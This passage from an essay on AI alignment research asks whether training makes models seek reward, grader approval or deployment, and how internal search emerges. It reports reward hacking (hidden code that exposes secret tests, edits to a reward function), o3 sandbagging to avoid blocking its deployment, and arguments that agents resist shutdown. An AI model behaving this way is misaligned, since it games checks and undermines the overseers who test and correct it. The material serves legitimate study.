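If helpfulness and reward-seeking earn the same reward, something else has to settle which of them grows. A toy model from the research group Geodesic suggests that it is the starting mix. Suppose a model fails a task in 60% of attempts, succeeds out of helpfulness in 30% and succeeds out of a wish for reward in 10%. Success earns 1 and failure 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The method is the same policy gradient that taught the two-action agent to go left. On average, it changes each motive's parameter by the motive's probability times its reward minus the average:

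helpfulness: 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18

wish for reward: 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06

Both motives become more common, but helpfulness grows faster because the model samples it more often. After one update, helpfulness goes from 3 times as common as the wish for reward to 3.4 times, and its lead keeps widening. If the wish for reward had started ahead, it would have grown faster instead. The model's success rate on the training task follows the same curve in both cases, so the success rate can't be used to tell the two runs apart.

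A model that starts out mostly honest can still learn to cheat if the grader rewards cheating. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and a trick always fools the grader. A mostly honest model first gets better at honest work, but with enough further training it switches to the trick. These examples involve only one task, so they don't show how the variety of tasks interacts with the model's starting mix of honest work and cheating.

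### Exploiting a test and valuing reward

Language models cheat on tests fairly often. Højmark and colleagues recount that when the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's trial submissions included hidden code that revealed what the secret tests contained. Many people took such behaviour, usually called *reward hacking*, as proof that models pursue reward after all.

Turner disagrees in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He distinguishes two behaviours that are both called "reward hacking". A model *games a specification* when it meets the stated requirements in an unintended way, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of computing them. A model *optimises reward* when it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward value. Nearly all known cases are of the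 first kind. A model can learn to write in the expected answers as a habit, much as the coin agent learned to run right, without ever thinking about reward.

As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step from minor cheating to editing its own reward function. The model edited the function in 8 of 33,000 trials. He also thinks a model's written remarks about reward are weak evidence that it values reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward" may be using a loose phrase for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself.

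The contrastive method is a better test than such remarks because it compares a model's behaviour under opposite beliefs. On a narrow reading, it comes close to the choice in Turner's definition, between reward without the task and the task without reward. When the late o3 checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it left the task unfinished 91% of the time, although the documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. But a model may also be honest for reasons other than reward. And under the terms of the bet Turner has offered, a reward optimiser must try to influence the reward signal itself, which the checkpoints had no chance to do in this experiment.

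A reader who replied to Turner took a position between the two, doubting that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, but thinking that it wants to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding problem. On this view, the evidence is against models being pure reward optimisers, but it suggests that reinforcement learning may make capable models at least partly pursue whatever training selects for.

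### Seeking whatever gets a model selected

Reward may not be special among the things a model could learn to pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that training preserves behaviour through a chain of causes. An action leads to reward, the reward sets how strongly training reinforces the action, and a model with the right behaviour then goes into use. A model could come to aim at any link in that chain. It might seek:

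- reward over the whole *episode*, meaning all the actions that share a reward
- the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it
- influence, meaning that its developers keep and deploy it, even if this costs it reward now

When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the first two aims recommend the same actions. They can recommend different actions when rewards arrive along the way. With a discount of 0.5, a reward of 1.5 one step later counts as 0.75, so an action that earns 1 immediately has a higher return. A model seeking the return on its action takes the 1, while a model seeking total reward waits for the 1.5.

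Redwood Research argues that all these aims are about as plausible as reward-seeking because, like reward-seeking, they are simple, apply in every task, and need less reasoning than a hidden long-term plan. A model with such a plan has to keep working out that pleasing its trainers serves its real goal. If a model never needs that extra step to decide what to do in training, it might gradually stop taking it.

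According to a participant in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common reaction to o3's reasoning at the end of the capability run was that it was "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker", and so less of a concern. The results of the underperformance test above fit that description poorly. In that test, the model learns that scoring above a threshold will prevent its deployment, and the released o3 scored badly on purpose, though in only about one sample in ten. A model that cared only about its grade in the current episode should have no reason to do this, unless it thought the grader wanted low scores. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya reversed the rule, so that scoring too low would block deployment, reasoning about being in an evaluation no longer increased over training. So consequences for deployment seem to affect at least some of the model's thinking.

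One proposed way to separate these aims is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own reward in a sealed environment. A model that seeks reward on the episode should accept and set its reward to the maximum. One that seeks influence should refuse, because it would expect its developers to discard a model that accepted. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and models already suspect that many such set-ups are tricks.

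### A final goal, a useful habit, or a search?

Højmark and colleagues use a definition that deliberately does not distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Both motives lead to the same actions while a grader is present, and changing the model's beliefs about what the grader likes affects both equally. An experimenter would have to change something else to tell the motives apart, such as whether approval still protects the model from retraining.

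The method establishes more than the experiments on the maze agent could. Changing a model's belief about the grader is like changing where the maze network represents the cheese. An agent that follows the cheese wherever an experimenter puts it probably pursues cheese, among other things. The late o3 checkpoint followed the grader's preference when researchers switched that preference between two opposite kinds of conduct. The documents never showed a model acting on the grader's preference, so the checkpoint had to connect what it had read with its own situation.

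Still, the model could be acting out of simple habit. It can follow a short rule such as "Find out what the grader likes and do that" without predicting what would happen under each option, much as the bandit agents may have relied on stored answers. In some transcripts, the model does compare what the user wants with what the grader wants before it picks. The researchers measured how much the final choice changed, but unlike Chen and colleagues in their four-in-a-row work, they did not delete the comparison to see whether the choice depended on it. The gap is therefore evidence about what the model's behaviour serves, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model searches.

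### Stable preferences as a rival objective

If there is a fixed objective, it may have nothing to do with graders. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then gave each outcome a score so that the higher-scoring one in a pair should usually be the model's choice. The scores fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also made fewer circular choices (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) and came closer to valuing a gamble at the average score of its possible results. The researchers took this as a sign that value systems emerge as models grow.

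Critics doubt that these choices reveal stable preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the values models express in surveys vary greatly with the format of the questions. A question that forces a choice also makes a model state a preference even if it has none. Mazeika and colleagues reversed the order of each pair to remove a bias towards the first or second option, but this controls for only one feature of the format.

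Even perfectly consistent answers would not show how a model chooses its actions. The model could have absorbed a consistent set of opinions from its training text and report them without using them to decide what to do. Similarly, a score fitted to a model's choices describes those choices, as the scoring formula did in four-in-a-row, but does not show that the model contains such a score.

If the late o3 checkpoint had a fixed preference between honesty and finishing its task, a new belief about the grader should have had little effect on how often it broke promises. The rate changed by 78 percentage points, so in that test approval explains the behaviour better than a stable preference for either honesty or finishing the task. One could add approval to the list of outcomes the model prefers, and its choices would look consistent again, but the two explanations would then no longer be alternatives.

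### The four questions

Reasoning models sometimes compare options in writing, weighing what the user asked for against what a grader might reward. We don't know how often they do this without writing it down. A model that followed a rule of doing whatever the grader likes would show the same gaps between what the user asked for and what it did, without comparing options.

A model's belief about what the grader prefers can decide which option it takes, and in those cases the belief serves as a standard for choosing. In the experiment on Claude Fable 5, the model's internal representation of the grader also affected its behaviour. But nobody has found a component that scores each option by the grade it would earn.

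The objective of satisfying the grader is not fixed, since its influence on o3 grew during training and it also varies between tasks. Behaviour can still look like the product of a fixed objective to satisfy the grader, combined with changing beliefs about what satisfies it. Unlike made-up utility functions that fit any behaviour, this description could have failed a test, because the researchers chose the belief first and then looked for the change in behaviour.

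None of these experiments measures how much comparing options improves a model's choices. The closest evidence is that Claude Fable 5 earned less reward when Anthropic steered it against its representation of the grader, which shows that the representation helped raise the score. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring this advantage directly, by comparing the rewards of attempts that reason about the grader with those that do not.

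## What makes internal search stronger or weaker, and why it matters

The Sokoban agent learned to plan although nobody trained it to, while the maze agent may have learned only to move towards cheese and corners. In 2019, before most of the evidence existed, Hubinger and colleagues argued that such differences depend on whether it is more efficient to optimise during training or when the network acts.

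### When training should produce a searcher

Suppose a task comes in N varieties, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimisation in total. Training spends f(x) of those bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every variety, and divides the rest among the N varieties as learned responses. Each variety then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

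and training settles on the x that makes this largest. Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If f(x) = x² and P = 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Varieties (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per variety with that search | Bits per variety with no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With ten varieties, search hardly matters. With a thousand, training does best to put everything into it.

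Training's bias towards simple solutions is a second pressure towards internal search. A general method for finding routes can take less room to store than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training on even a single maze might produce an agent that searches. Training on tic-tac-toe should not, because a few short rules are enough for perfect play.

A search also takes many steps and must store its intermediate results, so Hubinger and colleagues expected large networks with memory to be more likely to learn one. A penalty on running time should make learned search less likely, because it favours doing the work during training. Attaching a search program to the network should have the same effect, because it leaves the network less to do. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never find a search procedure that is useless until complete.

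Their last condition is that the network is trained to predict human behaviour. Such a network has to reason about beings who plan, and it might reuse the same mechanisms to do its own planning.

### Variety and compactness

Experiments on in-context learning support part of this argument. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes transformers trained on a fixed collection of regression tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, a network behaved as if it had memorised them all and only had to identify which one it was given, so it failed on new tasks. Above a threshold (about 2,900 tasks for small transformers), it could solve new ones. Memorising would still have given the best predictions on the training tasks, but the networks used a general method that was less accurate on them, as one would expect if training favours compact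 solutions.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change in several kinds of problem, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds it when the training tasks are similar to one another. However, a general method for fitting a line does not involve searching over actions.

That further step in the 2019 argument has held up less well in chess. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without a search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. Networks now play at master strength in a single pass. Leela's network does look ahead, but nobody has found a tree search inside it. The toy model probably fails here because it assumes that each variety needs a completely different policy. Chess positions have a lot in common, and a habit such as guarding the king is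 useful in millions of them.

There is little evidence on predicting people. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3, which predicts human chess moves without a search program, is right 57.1% of the time. An earlier, larger model was right 55.7% of the time, and adding search raised this only to 55.9%. Giving Maia-3 the previous seven positions helped substantially, perhaps because a player's recent moves reveal a plan. A model can evidently predict planners quite well without an external search, but we can't tell from these figures whether it plans internally.

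### Room to compute

Recurrence makes Sokoban much easier to learn. After 20 million training steps, Guez and colleagues' recurrent agent solved 80% of levels, while a deep feed-forward network, which has no memory, solved 14%. After a billion steps, they solved 99% and 96%. Two networks with a built-in planning structure reached only 56% and 57%, so flexible memory helped more than built-in planning.

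Bush and colleagues compared two smaller-budget versions of the recurrent agent. Before each move, one ran a single layer nine times and the other ran nine different layers once each. The single-layer agent solved 84.9% of levels, and the nine-layer agent solved 94.2%. Five extra thinking steps let the single-layer agent solve a further 0.8% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 5.3% for the nine-layer agent. Repeating a computation therefore helps less if the network has few different computations to repeat.

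They also found preliminary signs of planning in a feed-forward network of 24 blocks. Probes predicted the boxes' routes with increasing accuracy up to about the tenth block, and the player's path up to about the sixteenth. Altering the network's representation of the boxes' routes redirected the agent. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the network had a working plan by the tenth block.

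Leela's network looks ahead internally, even though Leela generates its training games with a tree search. This is some evidence against the idea that an attached search removes the need for an internal one. The likely reason is that the network learns to predict what the tree search will do, and looking ahead helps with this.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, gave a strong Leela network about 2,000 further steps of reinforcement learning through self-play with the search removed. If playing without external search creates pressure for internal search, the network should have begun to find deeper solutions. Its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%, though its playing strength hardly changed. But in the newly solved puzzles, the original network had already ranked the right move second or third. The training recovered no solution to which the original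 network had given less than about a 5% chance. It seems to have re-ranked moves that the network could already find. Two thousand steps is a short run, so this is only weak evidence against the prediction.

### What search costs

Ruoss and colleagues count roughly 30 legal moves in an average chess position, and another common estimate is 35. With 35, looking four moves ahead (two by each player) means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. Looking eight moves ahead means considering more than two trillion.

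Chess programs avoid most of this work by pruning. If one move keeps the game level and another allows a reply that wins a rook, the program can drop the second move without examining any other replies to it. A program that always looked at the best moves first would have to examine only about 2,450 positions to search four moves ahead. A trained policy can make good guesses about which moves are best.

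Outside board games, a planner usually has to learn to predict what its actions lead to, and its prediction errors accumulate over the length of a plan. If errors are independent, a model that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time gets all ten steps of a sequence right only about 60% of the time. Planners reduce this problem by taking only the first step or two of a plan, observing what happened and planning again.

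Search also tends to select options that have been scored too highly. Suppose ten moves are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average. With a hundred moves, it will be about 2.5 too high. If some moves are bad but have been scored highly by mistake, a wider search is more likely to choose one.

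A single forward pass also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another, such as finding an opponent's reply and then the answer to it. The number of options is less of a problem, because a network can work on many at once. The Sokoban agent, for example, extends several routes in parallel.

### Getting past the fixed number of steps

A recurrent network can compute for as long as it runs, but it may not have learned to use the time. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their Sokoban agent on puzzles made for people, many of them larger than its training levels, and gave it between 2 and 128 extra computation steps. On most sets of puzzles, two to four extra steps helped a little and more did not. The agent solved specially built zigzag levels only up to a size of 15 × 15.

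Language models can get past the limit by reasoning in writing. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model to write out a search tree, score the ends of the branches and carry the scores back to the first move. In one position it first preferred a queen move that did not win, but it found the only winning move after writing out three lines one step further. Its rating rose with the size of the tree it was told to write. The four-in-a-row models mostly failed to carry scores back, but nobody had trained them on worked examples.

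An external search program loosens the limit most, because it can call the network as often as time allows. The table gives ratings for three networks. The first is Braun's, and the second is a smaller network, with a thirteenth of the parameters, that Braun trained on the first one's games. The third is the language model of Schultz and colleagues, which is rated on a different scale.

| Searches per move | Braun's network | Small copy | Language model |
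|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1658 | not tested | 2923 |
| 100 | 2456 | not tested | 2988 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | not tested | 3157 |
| 2,000 | not tested | not tested | 3209 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 2697 | not tested |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 2873 | not tested |

The language model's initial judgements were much better, and it gained much less from search. Search is also a poor substitute for judgement, since the small copy with 100,000 searches was no stronger than the full network with 1,000. Better judgement makes search more effective. Monroe and colleagues raised the full Leela engine's rating by over 100 points by replacing its network with a transformer of about the same size. The strongest players, including Stockfish and Leela, all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on a standard list for April 2026.

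*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how far extra training can replace search during play in the board game Hex. Each tenfold increase in training computation cut the search needed for the same performance by a factor of about 15, until no search was left to replace. Suppose training takes a million units of computation and each move takes 15. Using nine million more units in training reduces each move to 1 unit, which saves computation overall after about 640,000 moves. Developers therefore have a reason to amortise search through extra training if they expect heavy use of a model, and to rely on search if they want the best possible answer to one hard problem.

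### Are mostly amortised agents safer?

Millidge, whose reward-bases model appeared in the case of the rats, argues that they are. Given more time, a tree search can find behaviour unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends almost entirely on its objective. More computing power only brings an amortised agent closer to its training data, with diminishing returns, so its abilities should grow gradually and its behaviour should stay near what people have already seen. Designers can make it safer by choosing the data as well as the reward. Millidge expects advanced AI to combine the two methods, as people do, with amortised responses producing most of the behaviour. He also doubts that a network with a fixed number of layers and no loops could contain a powerful search, though he accepts that one might form across many passes through the network.

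The fine-tuned Leela network behaved much as Millidge would predict. Policy-gradient training can reinforce only the moves that an agent tries, so Miłosz and colleagues could not raise the probability of moves that the network almost never tried. However, an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour can still fail. The coin agent, for example, did exactly what it had done in training and ran past the coin.

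One reply is that developers will build stronger optimisers because they are useful, as the gains in the table show. They don't need a new kind of network to do this. Schultz and colleagues built their planner from a single language model, which proposed moves, predicted the resulting positions and judged them. The planner played 286 points better than the model alone. Each of its parts is amortised, but the assembled program is a direct optimiser, so reassurances about the parts don't apply to it.

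Another reply is that in reinforcement learning, an agent produces its own training examples, and extra computing power mostly goes into producing more of them. If the agent explores enough, those examples will include strange solutions like those a direct optimiser would find, and training will amortise them.

Critics add that nobody has shown that a feed-forward network cannot search, and the 24-block Sokoban network suggests that one can, to a small extent. But every internal search that researchers have traced is short or specialised, while external search keeps improving play up to 100,000 steps, so Millidge's doubt about powerful search hidden within a single pass seems reasonable. That doubt is little reassurance about systems that run a network thousands of times per decision. These systems have one safety advantage over the Sokoban network, because programmers who write the search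 themselves can find its objective and change it.

### Drives that can be satisfied

A related hope is to give agents bounded drives like hunger. Such an agent would stop seeking something once it had enough, as an animal stops eating when it is full, rather than keep trying to maximise its supply.

Whether this makes an agent safe depends on how it chooses. An agent that responds only to its present need stops when that need is met. An agent that plans to keep its future needs low has reason to keep acting even when it is sated, because although its drive is bounded, it can always make future satisfaction a little more certain. If it faces a 1% chance of a shortage next year, and a stockpile would cut that to 0.1%, it should build the stockpile and resist anyone who might take it away.

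*Satisficing* agents avoid this trap by accepting any outcome that is good enough. Turner showed in 2021 that they can still tend to seek power, in the sense of keeping their options open. Suppose an agent can let itself be shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves it a choice of three. Its ranking of the four outcomes is random, and it picks at random between the top two. Shutdown is in the top two for half of the possible rankings, and the agent then picks it half the time. It therefore accepts shutdown a quarter of the time, as often as an agent that always takes the best outcome. Lowering its standards doesn't make it more likely to accept shutdown, because three of the four outcomes still require it to stay on.

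The result is a count over possible goals, but training does not pick goals at random. The result also depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable outcomes. An agent that allows the shutdown whenever that is good enough accepts it half the time instead of a quarter. A satisfied animal that lies down and sleeps follows this kind of rule. Bounded drives look safer when satisfaction leads to inaction, but the bound alone does not ensure that it will.

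### What the argument for dangerous goals requires

The classic argument for worrying about goal-directed AI is that resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable planner will pursue them whatever its final goal is. The planner has to search enough to discover that these steps help, but a shallow search may suffice if amortised knowledge supplies the options. An agent that had to invent the idea of disabling its off switch would need a long search through unfamiliar actions, but one that had read about the idea would only have to compare it with the alternatives.

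The agent's horizon matters too, because acquiring power usually means giving up some reward now for more later. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, but could spend ten steps earning nothing and then earn 2 per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, carrying on is worth 10 and the detour about 7. With a discount factor of 0.99, carrying on is worth 100 and the detour about 181. An agent with the higher discount factor therefore takes the detour and one with the lower does not, although both have the same goal and can foresee the same consequences. Trained agents differ in how far ahead they plan. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban agent planned to the end of the level, while the same kind of network playing a simple Pac-Man seemed to plan only as far as the next pill or ghost and often changed its plan.

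Finally, the goal has to last as long as the plan. An agent whose goal changes every few minutes has little reason to spend a week gathering resources, unless it also cares about what it will want later. The goal can be temporary, and it can be stored outside the network. A program that gives a language model the same written instruction at every step can keep it working towards the same goal for weeks, even if the model has no lasting goal of its own.
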